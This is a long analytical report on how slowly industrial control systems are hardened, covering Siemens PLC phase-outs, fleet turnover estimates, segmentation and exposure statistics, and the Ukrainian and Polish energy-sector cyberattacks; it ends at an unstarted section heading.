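Manufacturers withdraw a controller in stages. Siemens first announces the phase-out, then stops selling the product new, and supplies spare parts for some years after that. Patti Engineering's *Siemens Product Upgrade Planning*, a table of Siemens' notices, gives the dates of the first two stages for the S7-300. In a statement on Parmley Graham's *ET 200M* page, Siemens promises spare parts for ten years after the phase-out. The first generation of the S7-1200 is now nearing its phase-out, and Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1200* gives the dates.

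| | S7-300 | S7-1200, first generation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1994 | 2009 |
| Phase-out | 1 October 2023 | 1 November 2026 |
| Last sale as a new product | 1 October 2025 | 31 October 2027 |
| Last spare parts (planned) | About 2033 | About 2036 |
| Launch to last spare parts | 39 years | 27 years |

Siemens sold the S7-300 for 31 years, and for about 13 of those years customers could have bought an S7-1500 instead. An S7-300 bought in September 2025 that lasts 20 years will run until 2045, 12 years after Siemens plans to stop supplying spare parts. Some owners seem to keep controllers long after sales end. Siemens stopped selling the S7-200 in 2014, but *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) lists it among current targets.

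Replacing old control hardware involves rewiring and testing as well as installing new parts. The S7-300 belongs to the same generation as the ET 200M, a set of modules that connect sensors and motors to the controller. Siemens Energy's *PCS7 I/O upgrade* (2026) describes how to replace those modules with the current type. An engineer has to exchange the mounting rail, check that the new modules fit in the cabinet and that the existing wires are long enough, and move every wire from a screw terminal to a push-in one. Siemens Energy recommends testing each circuit from end to end afterward. The plant may also have to convert the network that links the modules to the PLC.

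Transferring the program can be easier, as Siemens offers S7-1200 owners a tool that automatically moves program components to the second generation. But most of the work on the ET 200M is physical and has to wait for an outage. A critic quoted by SC Media complains that rules on critical infrastructure tend to be written as if such retrofits were possible and cost nothing.

### How quickly a fleet turns over

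If controllers last 20 years instead of the 10 to 15 that NIST gives, and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace 5% of the fleet each year. Even if every new controller is secure, half the fleet is still insecure after ten years.

This is probably optimistic. Many owners replace a controller when it breaks or when they rebuild the plant around it, whatever its age. If they replace 5% of the remaining old controllers each year, the insecure share after t years is 0.95^t, which falls to half after 13.5 years.

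The ten-year figure also assumes that owners can buy only secure controllers. The table compares the insecure share in that case with the share if the old model stays on sale for the first 13 years, as with the S7-300 and S7-1500, and makes up half of all purchases in that time. The one-half share is invented for illustration. Years are counted from when the secure controller goes on sale.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
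|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year life, every new unit secure | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% of remaining old units replaced each year | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 20-year life, old model on sale for 13 years | 75% | 32.5% | 7.5% |

When the old model stays on sale, the insecure share takes 16.5 years instead of ten to fall to half. A manufacturer could therefore have shortened that time by more than six years by withdrawing the old model as soon as the secure one was ready. That would have caused trouble for customers, because a plant built around the S7-300 needs compatible parts when something fails. Spare parts slow the turnover further, because until about 2033 an owner whose S7-300 breaks can replace it with another S7-300.

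Risk can fall faster than the share of insecure controllers. At the normal replacement rate of 5% a year, an owner with 100 old PLCs can remove much of the risk in two years by first replacing the ten that outsiders could most easily reach or that could do the most harm.

### The Windows computers around the controllers

The computers that program and supervise PLCs also become outdated. The US government tested Stuxnet in 2010 on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in April 2014. If a plant installed an XP workstation in 2010 and kept it for NIST's 10 to 15 years, the machine ran without regular security patches for its last 6 to 11 years, unless the owner had arranged special support.

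A new PLC programmed from an unsupported computer still has much of the old weakness, because an intruder who takes over the computer can load malicious code onto the PLC, as Stuxnet did.

The number of plants still running such machines is uncertain because internet scans can't detect them. Replacing the workstation is usually easier than rewiring a controller cabinet, but the engineering software for an old PLC may not run on a current version of Windows. The owner may then have to keep the old computer for as long as the controller stays in service.

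### What Stuxnet changed, and what it left alone

After Stuxnet, researchers began to pay more attention to control systems, which probably explains part of the rise in advisories since 2011. Siemens now has a team that publishes its own advisories. Stuxnet's effect on the controllers themselves is harder to judge. Siemens added cryptography within three years of the worm's discovery, which looks like a reaction. But it may have already planned some of the changes, because it launched the S7-1200 before anyone reported Stuxnet and new product lines take years to develop.

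Governments came to treat control systems as targets. In the United States, CISA runs a voluntary programme called CyberSentry, which places sensors on private companies' networks, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helps analyse the data. This work depends on budgets and staff, and at a July 2025 hearing marking fifteen years since Stuxnet's discovery, Representative Eric Swalwell said that CISA had recently lost about 1,000 employees. Garbarino told the same hearing that groups affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards had recently targeted industrial control systems in the US, including in water and health care.

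Energy Central's *What are the unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) argues that witnesses and members at the hearing were wrong to concentrate on network security and information sharing. Stuxnet used the network only to reach the controllers, where it changed their logic and supplied false process signals while it damaged the machinery. The criticism is fair for old PLCs, because an S7-300 still doesn't check who is programming it after fifteen years of advisories and monitoring. But an attacker has to reach the controller first, and a plant can block a route to it much sooner than it can replace every PLC.

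### Can an old controller stay if the barrier around it is sound?

There is a good case for keeping an S7-300 that no outsider can reach. A well-isolated S7-300 is probably safer than an S7-1500 that is open to the internet, and the 1518 MFP flaws show that new controllers need to be isolated too. An owner who has to isolate the controller either way may reasonably ask what a new PLC adds.

Authentication in the controller sometimes adds little protection. Stuxnet worked through the engineers' own software, so a controller that authenticates the workstation might well have accepted the worm's code too. Infosecurity Magazine describes an April 2025 attack in which intruders opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam for four hours, reportedly by using weak credentials on an internet-connected control panel. A newer controller would probably also have accepted commands from that panel. Authentication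 helps most against an intruder who is already on the control network but hasn't taken over a machine that the controller trusts.

However, Stuxnet was built to cross this kind of barrier. Symantec thought the target computers were unlikely to have an internet connection, but Stuxnet could reach them on a removable drive. Few attackers could have managed this at the time. Symantec estimated that the project may have taken five to ten core developers six months, besides managers and testers. The attackers also needed copies of the industrial hardware, and digital certificates stolen from two companies. A barrier that only such a team can cross protects most water utilities well, as long as such teams remain rare.

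The barrier also has to last as long as the controller behind it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each year there is a 5% chance that someone gets through, for instance because a contractor has installed a new remote-access link. The chance of at least one break-in is then 14% over three years and 64% over twenty. Any constant annual risk accumulates in the same way. Relying on a barrier therefore makes sense for an S7-300 that the owner will retire in a few years, but much less for one bought in 2025 that may run until 2045.

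A barrier also protects only the controllers that the owner knows about. The forgotten devices that dos Santos describes are still on the network and may have no barrier. An owner who wants to keep old PLCs should therefore first list them and trace every connection to them, including the laptops and removable drives that engineers carry in. Where a forged command could injure someone, replacing the controller is worth the outage even if the barrier looks sound. The other controllers can wait for the next rebuild, which for S7-300 owners should probably come before spare parts run out in about 2033.

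## How far have control networks been separated from office networks and the internet?

Anyone on the internet can still reach roughly 100,000 industrial control devices, about as many as in 2017. The separation between office and control networks inside plants is harder to measure, but consultants keep finding gaps in it. Intruders often enter through remote-access links that operators set up for their own staff and vendors.

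### How a utility divides its network

If a water utility has 100 devices on a flat control network, meaning one with no internal barriers, any device can send messages to any other, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. If the utility divides the network into ten zones of ten devices, only 10 × 45 = 450 pairs can communicate freely. It then opens the few links between zones that the process needs. An intruder who takes over a laptop at one pumping station can still stop the pump there, but can't directly reach pumps in other zones.

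Before dividing a network into zones, engineers have to list every device and record what it communicates with. If the list is incomplete, a new firewall rule may cut off a pump or miss a forgotten modem. In a SANS survey summarised by Dragos (2025), 31% of respondents had no central inventory of remote access points. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, reports that in Dragos's experience, most networks shown in diagrams as fully segmented have external connections.

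The utility places a buffer network between the office and the plant, with a firewall on each side. For example, the plant's historian copies yesterday's pumping figures to a second historian in the buffer network, where a manager can read them. Malware on the manager's computer then has no direct route to the plant.

Remote vendors and engineers typically connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, to a jump host, which is a locked-down computer in the buffer network. The jump host requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and the firewall behind it lets each engineer reach only the equipment they maintain. The plant also needs its own user accounts, because if it shares them with the office, one stolen office password may give access to both.

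A one-way gateway is a stronger barrier. It has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side, so no message can travel back into the plant, whatever software an attacker controls. But engineers also can't repair a PLC or change a set point through it, so a utility that needs remote support has to keep a second, two-way route, which attackers will look for.

Operators often undo part of this work. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Insights from the Frontlines* describes firewall rules that let commonly attacked protocols through, control networks with no barriers behind the first firewall, and people browsing the web from inside the control network. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Year in Review 2023* reports that the company's analysts found unexpected remote-access tools running in over 10% of the control networks they searched for intruders that year.

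### What Dragos found at its customers' plants

Dragos publishes yearly figures on what its consultants find when they assess industrial networks. The table uses Dragos's announcement for 2021, the two reviews above for 2022 and 2023, a Dragos press release for the last 2023 figure, and Dragos's *Launched* (2026) and *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* for 2025.

| Year | Share with segmentation problems | What Dragos counted | Outside connections |
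|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 77% | Improper network segmentation | 70% had external connections |
| 2022 | 50% | Issues with network segmentation | 53% had external connections |
| 2023 | 28% | Segmentation issues or badly configured firewalls | 20% had findings on externally facing networks |
| 2025 | 81% | Poor segmentation between IT and OT | 53% had internet-facing systems |

For 2024, Dragos quoted its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, as seeing stronger segmentation, but he gave no percentage.

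Much of the change in Dragos's figures must come from who it assessed and what it counted. The figures imply that the industry fixed most of its networks in two years and then lost all the gains in the next two, but plants that need planned outages for much of this work can't change that fast.

Segmentation problems are much more common in some sectors than others, so the overall rate depends on the mix of customers. In 2023 the consultants reported these problems in 58% of engagements with manufacturers and 36% of those in transportation, according to Dragos (2024). Suppose, for illustration, that the rate outside manufacturing averaged 15%. The overall rate would be 28% (0.3 × 58% + 0.7 × 15%) if manufacturers made up 30% of the sample and 45% if they made up 70%, even if no plant had changed its network.

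A different mix of sectors can't explain the 81%, because even manufacturing, the sector with the highest rate in 2023, was only at 58%. Either networks got worse, Dragos saw weaker companies within each sector, or it counted differently.

The counting method may have changed. The 2023 figure is a share of all engagements, including any that did not examine the network's design and so were unlikely to produce a finding about it. For 2025, one Dragos account describes the 81% as a share of assessments, while the other describes it as a share of all reports by its services team. The accounts also differ on monitoring. The first says 46% of assessments found adequate monitoring of the control network, while the second says 46% of architecture reviews found substantial deficiencies in it.

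When Dragos consultant Markus Mueller discussed the fall from 50% to 28% in Plant Services' *Ransomware attacks are on the rise for industry*, he said the company had been able to examine its data more closely for the 2023 report. He didn't present the fall as progress either.

The series therefore can't show whether segmentation has improved, but faults are clearly common even among companies that can pay for consultants. The 81% may include minor faults, so the 42% of reports in 2025 with at least one major finding on network architecture is probably a better guide to serious ones.

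The figures on outside connections have the same problem, though the earliest ones are described more consistently. The share of customers with such connections was 70% in 2021, more than double the 2020 share, which was therefore below 35%. It may have risen because the pandemic kept engineers and vendors away from plants. Dragos partly credits multi-factor login for the drop to 53% in 2022, which is a little odd because a second proof of identity makes a connection safer without removing it.

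### How many devices can anyone on the internet reach?

Internet scans give a longer record. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) collects the early counts, and Mladenov and colleagues list most of the later ones.

| Year | Devices counted | Suspected decoys | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 8,000 | – | – |
| 2014 | About 13,500 | – | – |
| 2016 | 60,000 to 65,000 | 0.1% | Researchers' own scans |
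| 2017 | About 101,000 | 1% | Shodan |
| 2020 | About 106,000 | 8% | Four search engines |
| 2023 | About 100,000 | – | Method not published |
| April 2024 | About 140,000 | 15% | Censys |
| January 2025 | About 150,000 | 25% | Censys |
| 2025 | 68,243 | Some, number uncertain | Shodan |
| 2026 | Nearly 20 million "OT-related" devices | – | Method not stated |

The count of 68,243 is from Rodda and Mavroudis, and those for 2024 and January 2025 are from Mladenov and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Most of the gap between the two teams' counts comes from differences in what they included. The Delft team counted 119,534 hosts in April 2024, excluding suspected decoys. About 30,000 of these used protocols that Rodda and Mavroudis didn't search for, chiefly one for building controls, one for fuel-tank gauges and one for debugging. Without them, the Delft count is about 89,000.

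Differences between the search engines may account for the remaining 21,000 or so. Censys, which the Delft team used, scans every port on every address, while Shodan scans only a selection and misses devices on unusual ports. Dodson and colleagues cite a study in which only about half of the exposed devices using BACnet, a protocol for building automation, were on its standard port. The counts can be reconciled only roughly, because the scans were run at different times and Rodda and Mavroudis also searched for some protocols that the Delft team left out.

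Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), a summary of research with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, gives the 20 million figure alongside a 332% increase in exposed devices and services. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* dates that increase to 2024.

Counting open ports instead of confirmed protocol replies would explain part of the difference. In June 2019, Dodson and colleagues searched Shodan for the port that EtherNet/IP uses and got 55,989 results, of which only 8,501 gave a proper EtherNet/IP reply. But even the Delft team's ratio of 23 to 1 between the two methods would raise 150,000 hosts to only about 3.5 million.

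Changing addresses can also inflate a count. Many internet providers periodically give customers new addresses, so one controller can appear as several over a year. The Delft team counted 110,217 apparently real devices in January 2024 and 119,534 in April, but 45,106 of the April addresses were new. Counting every address seen on either date would give about 155,000, or 30% more than the April count. Even so, the 20 million must include a great deal of equipment that isn't a controller, perhaps routers, cameras and office servers at industrial companies, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many pumps or breakers a stranger could operate.

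Decoys matter more to the trend. Some can be identified because they combine protocols that no real device would. The Delft team found 1,485 hosts that answered both as power-grid equipment and as a fuel-tank gauge, and all of them matched the signature of a known decoy program. The team suspected that 92% of the hosts using ProConOS, a controller protocol, were decoys. Its method identified both decoys that the team set up as a test, but it would have classified a decoy with a single open port on a company's network as real.

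With decoys removed, the number of devices exposed to the internet has been fairly level since 2017. It rose more than tenfold between 2011 and 2017, though better scanning probably accounts for part of that. The Delft count of real devices went from about 110,000 in January 2024 to roughly 112,500 a year later. The later figure may be somewhat higher, since the team writes that the number increased throughout the period. The count has not fallen steadily, as one would expect if owners were taking devices offline faster than others connected them.

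### Why owners left devices exposed

Dodson and colleagues tracked more than 10,000 exposed devices over four years by the serial numbers and names they reported to scanners. More than 60% stayed connected at the same address for years. Fewer than 25% ever received a software update, and among PLCs from Siemens and Allen-Bradley, Rockwell's controller brand, the share was under 2%. Owners were also connecting the newest hardware, with software released in 2019, so exposure wasn't limited to older equipment.

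Many owners exposed their devices on purpose. Nearly 60% of the Allen-Bradley devices were on mobile networks, mostly at fixed addresses, which suggests they were at remote field sites that someone wanted to monitor from elsewhere. Other owners probably exposed theirs by accident. A manual may explain how to put a controller's web page online without mentioning that the same socket also accepts industrial commands, so an owner can secure the web page as instructed and still let strangers send commands to a pump the controller runs.

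Manufacturers advise owners not to connect controllers to the internet, or to put a security appliance in front of them if they must. A basic appliance can cost as much as the controller, and the owner generally needs one at each end of the link, which can triple the hardware bill. The appliances also need maintenance. Dodson and colleagues argue that an owner who sees little risk may be rational not to buy them.

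The researchers had some evidence that the risk was low. A security company gave them a year of data from 120 realistic decoys in 22 countries. Roughly 1,000 of the about 80,000 interactions were attempts to change how equipment behaved, and all but nine of these came from variants of Mirai, a program that hijacks routers and webcams. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on hacking forums and found fewer than 30 relevant threads about control systems.

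The team thought criminals had better targets. The largest group of exposed devices from a single manufacturer numbered fewer than 10,000, compared with billions of phones and computers. Test equipment could cost thousands of dollars. A controller holds little data worth a ransom, and a plant can replace a locked controller as it would a broken one.

Nine attacks on 120 decoys is about one for every 13 decoys in a year, which might still worry an owner. Dodson and colleagues warn against using the decoys to estimate a rate, because the attackers may have been testing a tool on a random device or may have mistaken a decoy for a specific target. The owner's calculation also omits the harm to a town that loses its water supply.

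The argument's bigger weakness is that it depends on what criminals wanted in 2020. A government or political group doesn't need to make money from an attack. Dodson and colleagues expected interest to grow as controllers came to share more software, and pointed out that the threat can change very quickly once unskilled attackers have one capable tool. From March to July 2025, a group called KAMACITE scanned exposed operator screens, motor drives, power meters and gateways in the United States, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. Dragos, which tracks the group, found no evidence that it broke into any of them.

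### Two ways past the barrier

In the April 2025 attack on a Norwegian dam, the control panel was directly exposed to the internet and reportedly had weak credentials, so the intruders didn't need to exploit a software flaw or go through an office network. Putting the panel behind a VPN with a second login step probably would have helped, but patching it wouldn't have.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, gets past better defences. It is known for staying inside US utilities' networks for long periods, using valid accounts instead of conspicuous malware. Dragos tracks an overlapping group as VOLTZITE, and Help Net Security reports that another group, SYLVANITE, breaks into companies and hands the access to VOLTZITE.

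Help Net Security also describes a break-in at a US utility in May 2025. The attackers exploited two flaws in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile, a program for managing employees' phones. They copied user details and login tokens from its database, then used them to move to other machines inside the network. Nobody had been recording traffic in the neighbouring networks, so investigators couldn't confirm whether the attackers had moved toward the control systems.

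An intruder using a real employee's login is hard to tell apart from that employee. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests in 2025, testers used administration tools already on customers' machines without setting off an alert. The hacking group VOLTZITE has reached engineering workstations, where it copied configuration and alarm data and studied what makes a process stop.

Stolen credentials for a VPN or jump host were involved in 73% of all the incidents Dragos has ever responded to. These cases come only from companies that noticed something and called for help, so the share among all intrusions may be different. The figure still points to a drawback of separation, because a utility that closes every other route depends heavily on the security of the one it leaves open. In 2025, 49% of the reports by Dragos's services team had elevated findings on remote access. Dragos also reports that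 ransomware and other common malware exploited weaknesses such as shared passwords and logins without a second factor.

### Are new connections cancelling out the barriers?

Segmentation seems to limit damage where operators enforce it. TechTarget reports that Dragos noticed significant differences in outcome between 2024 ransomware victims with strict segmentation and those without it. This matters because about 70% of the 2023 incidents affecting control systems in Dragos's data began on the IT side.

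But the growth of remote access in the Fortinet survey suggests that operators have kept adding links while they build barriers. Vendors want to maintain equipment from a distance, and managers want production data for analysis. Each link may be reasonable, and a well-run jump host is much safer than an open port, but every link adds a route that someone has to list, monitor and eventually close.

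Separation has probably stalled. More plants may have a firewall and a buffer network than ten years ago, but the number of exposed devices hasn't fallen, and the other evidence doesn't show that plants are adding barriers faster than connections. The total number of control devices in use is uncertain. If it has grown since 2017, the share that is exposed has shrunk.

Exposure can end quickly when the right person hears about it. The Delft team told a large energy company in Northern Europe about an exposed device, and the company confirmed the exposure was accidental and acted. But four German plants hadn't replied after 90 days, and their controllers were still online. A Dutch internet provider with 246 apparently real control systems on its network said it would consider informing the customers.

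Working through internet providers may be the faster way to take devices off the public internet. About 98% of the real devices in the Delft scans were on providers' networks, and five providers carried around a quarter of the total. The largest was the US mobile carrier Verizon, with 9.9%, or roughly 11,800 devices. Verizon could take these off the public internet by moving their connections to private addresses, without changes to any PLC. Owners who rely on the public address would lose remote access until they set up a VPN, so the carrier would have to warn them first.

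## What did the attacks on Ukraine's power grid change?

Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* lists three confirmed power cuts caused by Russian hackers in Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. Power came back within a day each time. After the first attack, this was largely because staff could still operate the grid by hand, a skill they had long before the attack. There is much less evidence that Ukrainian control systems have become harder to break into.

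### The first blackout

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, dispatchers at regional Ukrainian power companies found that their keyboards and mice had stopped responding. They could only watch as attackers opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The attackers hit three companies within 30 minutes of each other and operated breakers at more than 50 substations, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). About 225,000 customers lost electricity.

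The intruders probably got in through e-mails with infected Office attachments. They seem to have had access for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the centre through which North American power companies share security information. They stole employees' logins and entered the control networks through the companies' own VPNs, which apparently didn't require a second proof of identity. Then they opened the breakers with legitimate remote-access and control software. E-ISAC and SANS knew of no code that exploited a software flaw, so patching probably would not have prevented the blackout.

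The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, changed passwords, and overwrote the firmware of converters that link substations to the control room. Even the manufacturer could not repair those converters, so the companies had to replace them. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, lost 30 substations for three hours, and the whole outage lasted several hours. But in its update of 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, ICS-CERT still described all three companies as running under constraints.

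### The attacks that followed

| Date | Target | Loss | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers | Several hours |
| 17 December 2016 | Transmission substation in Kyiv | About 200 megawatts | About an hour |
| April 2022 | Substations (Industroyer2) | No blackout | – |
| 10 October 2022 | Substations of one organisation | Not published | Less than a day |
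| January 2024 | District heating in Lviv | More than 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days |

In 2016, the intruders moved from the office network into the control network and released Industroyer, malware that could send commands to breakers by itself. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2017) analyses the malware but describes it only as "reportedly" used in the attack. The attackers also targeted a protection relay, which detects and isolates faults, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023).

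In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team and the security company ESET intercepted Industroyer2, a newer version of the Industroyer malware, before it could cause a blackout.

Proska and colleagues at the security company Mandiant investigated the October 2022 attack and attribute it to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. They could not establish how the group first got in, but it had a tool on an internet-facing server by June and may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months. The attackers then used a program that came with the control software, probably to open breakers. Two days later they wiped computers on the office network but not the SCADA system. The power cut lasted less than a day, according to SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last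 year*.

The Lviv attack cut off heat instead of electricity during freezing weather. The intruders used the FrostyGoop malware and probably entered through an internet-facing router.

### What changed between the attacks?

After the first blackout, a US team that included the FBI and the Department of Energy travelled to Ukraine. A joint working group with the Ukrainian government and the power companies started on 18 January 2016, less than four weeks after the attack. By 18 March, ICS-CERT and E-ISAC had both issued detailed advice. They told operators to require a second login step for remote access, watch for unusual accounts and traffic, and prepare for their control systems to be used against them. E-ISAC and SANS also recommended stocking spare devices and rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly.

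The Kyiv attack came nine months later. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year might not have had a chance to install anything in that time.

The advisers disagreed about how much whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, would have helped. ICS-CERT thought it would have stopped the malware in the e-mails and the program that wiped the computers. E-ISAC and SANS thought it would have done little to prevent the blackout itself, because the attackers had used approved remote-access tools. Both may be right, since whitelisting could have made the recovery easier without preventing the blackout.

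The investigations describe recommended changes in much more detail than the changes operators made, so most of the evidence comes from the outcomes of later attacks.

The October 2022 attack suggests that some barriers were still weak. The victim's SCADA software was no longer supported, and by default it accepted commands from the program that the attackers used. The manufacturer had disabled this function by default in version 9.4, released in 2014, before the first blackout, but the victim was still running an older version in 2022. This was only one organisation, and others may have done better. Replacing control software is also harder during a war, when a utility is least able to tolerate planned outages.

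Detection probably improved more, although unevenly. In 2015, only one of the six organisations that the US team interviewed monitored its control network as ICS-CERT recommended. That organisation was not among the three that lost power, but a single case can't show that monitoring made the difference. In at least one of the affected companies, the attackers had created unauthorised accounts weeks before the blackout, and ICS-CERT thought monitoring would have revealed them. The interception of Industroyer2 in 2022 shows that defenders could by then catch an attack on the grid in time, but six months later Sandworm reached another SCADA system and cut the power.

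Researchers elsewhere also used the attacks to improve detection. In *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), for example, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE used the 2016 attack as a test case for designing detection rules. Some of the rules were still experimental, and others were ready for use. Such rules help only utilities that collect the necessary data and have someone to respond to an alarm.

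### Switching by hand

A crew can drive to a substation, disconnect the remote control and close a breaker there, even if every computer in the control room is infected. The Ukrainian companies had no plan for attackers taking over their control systems, but ICS-CERT credited their quick recovery to their experience with manual operation. It warned that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation and so needs a more thorough plan.

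How long this takes depends on the number of crews. Suppose one visit takes half an hour, including the drive. Five crews would then need three hours to restore the 30 substations that Kyivoblenergo lost. If an attacker opened breakers at 300 substations, they would need 30 hours without sleep. A utility that has cut its field staff because automation works so well may need days to restore power manually.

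Manual switching also doesn't keep an attacker out, and it can fail if equipment is damaged. If protection relays aren't working when a crew reconnects a line, a fault could wreck a transformer, which takes a long time to replace. In wartime, crews may also have to travel during air raids. Still, a utility can train crews and keep paper diagrams without waiting for a vendor or buying new controllers, so manual switching is one of the quicker protections to build.

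### Why did later power cuts do less damage?

The later attacks on electricity appear smaller than the first, but that may not be because hardening worked. The outages were already short in 2015, before the foreign advice arrived, largely because of manual switching. The Lviv attack also doesn't fit a steady decline, since it left residents without heat for longer than any of the power cuts lasted.

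Proska and colleagues attribute the narrower attacks mainly to the war. Hackers working at a wartime pace have less time to prepare several kinds of damage, and the Russian military, which can also destroy substations with missiles, may care most about the command that cuts the power. The October 2022 blackout coincided with missile strikes on infrastructure in several cities, including the victim's, but Mandiant lacked the evidence to say whether the two were coordinated. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought the cyberattack was meant to have a psychological effect.

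The 2022 attack suggests that better barriers were not the main reason, since they should have forced attackers to spend more time or use more elaborate tools. Mandiant thinks Sandworm may have developed the part of that attack aimed at the control system in as little as two months, and that part used a program already on the victim's computer. The attack therefore probably took fewer resources than the one in 2015. However, the target ran outdated software, and better-defended utilities may have kept the same group out. Utilities rarely publicise failed attacks, so outsiders cannot calculate how the success rate has changed.

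Attackers' mistakes may also have helped keep the power cuts small. Mandiant found it odd that the 2022 attackers deleted some traces from the SCADA system but didn't run their wiping program there, and suggested that different teams had failed to coordinate. Not wiping the system may have made recovery easier, but it didn't affect whether the breakers opened. On the whole, the war explains the smaller power cuts better than hardening does, except in April 2022, when defenders stopped an attack.

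### The same weaknesses in Poland ten years later

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks. They were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. A different agency is behind Sandworm.

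Every affected farm had a combined firewall and VPN gateway that was reachable from the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Some gateways had gone unpatched for long periods. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs, but it noted that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across several sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to many of them. Once inside, the attackers found other basic weaknesses.

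| Equipment | Weakness | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi substation controllers | Default account, firmware signature check not in use | Installed corrupted firmware |
| Mikronika substation controllers | Default password | Deleted all files |
| Hitachi protection relays at two sites | Default account that the maker's instructions would have disabled | Deleted essential files |
| Moxa serial converters | Default password | Reset them and changed their addresses |
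| Some operator-screen computers | Default administrator password | Wiped data |

A non-default administrator password was enough to protect some operator-screen computers. The attackers tried to crack the password, failed and left those computers undamaged.

Using the firmware check properly would have taken more work, because it required an update as well as a changed setting. The check verifies the manufacturer's digital signature before a controller accepts new firmware. Hitachi introduced it in version 13.2.1, but three of the four versions in use at the farms were older, and no owner of the newer one had switched it on. Even with the check on, an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in version 13.7.7.

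US officials had recommended much of this after the first Ukrainian blackout. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of their alert, advised a second login step in February 2016. A restricted version in March added signature checks against the kind of firmware damage seen in Ukraine. Almost ten years later, the Polish farms used neither. Such protections cost far less than a new control system, so equipment lifetimes explain little of the delay. Small, unmanned sites often depend on an installation company for security, and owners who never see the passwords may assume someone has changed them.

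The cyberattack on Poland's energy sector is evidence of how slowly other countries learned from the attacks on Ukraine, but it is weak evidence about Ukraine's own utilities. Polish operators had much less experience of destructive attacks than Ukrainian operators did, and CERT Polska called this one the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

### Why there was no blackout in Poland

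At the farms, the attackers destroyed the equipment used to monitor and control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. CERT Polska warned that the attackers' level of access could have let them disrupt generation too, but it found that losing all 30 sites, which were small, would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

At the large heating plant, a security program stopped wiping malware that the antivirus software had missed. The program had placed decoy files on the plant's computers and blocked the malware when it began to alter those files, by which time it had already started on more than 100 machines. Someone had been active in the plant's network as early as March, and the security program had flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords months before the attack. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible for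 both the earlier activity and the attack. Either way, the plant had several chances to remove an intruder before the malware ran.

A Polish minister said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That seems to conflict with CERT Polska's analysis of the grid. The figure matches the number of customers the large plant supplies with heat, so the minister may have meant a loss of heat.

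A smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came closer to losing its supply. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that hackers had stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment on the same morning. They switched Siemens controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password. The controllers included an S7-300, an S7-1200 and an S7-1500, so newer models did not protect the plant. About half an hour after the attack, while the hackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

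The plant first blamed the failure on a contractor's error, because maintenance was under way, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without those attacks, the incident might never have been recorded as a cyberattack, and other unexplained failures may be missing from the record for the same reason.

The attackers bypassed the heating plant's firewall by going through a private mobile network. Grid operators often use such networks to communicate with wind farms and power plants, and the industry has tended to trust them because they are separate from the public internet. The attackers broke into a wind farm, took over its mobile router and scanned the private network. They found a PLC at the heating plant that still had its default password, and entered the plant's control network through it. Once inside, they tried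 to log in to the firewall but failed.

The grid operator had protected its own systems by requiring farms to communicate with it over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's network. But it had left devices on the mobile network able to connect to each other, a common configuration in Poland and, CERT Polska believes, in many other countries. CERT Polska recommends blocking such connections wherever the process doesn't need them. It also advises plants that use a private mobile network they can't inspect to filter its traffic as strictly as they would traffic from the internet.

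## Have binding rules made power companies and pipelines harden faster?

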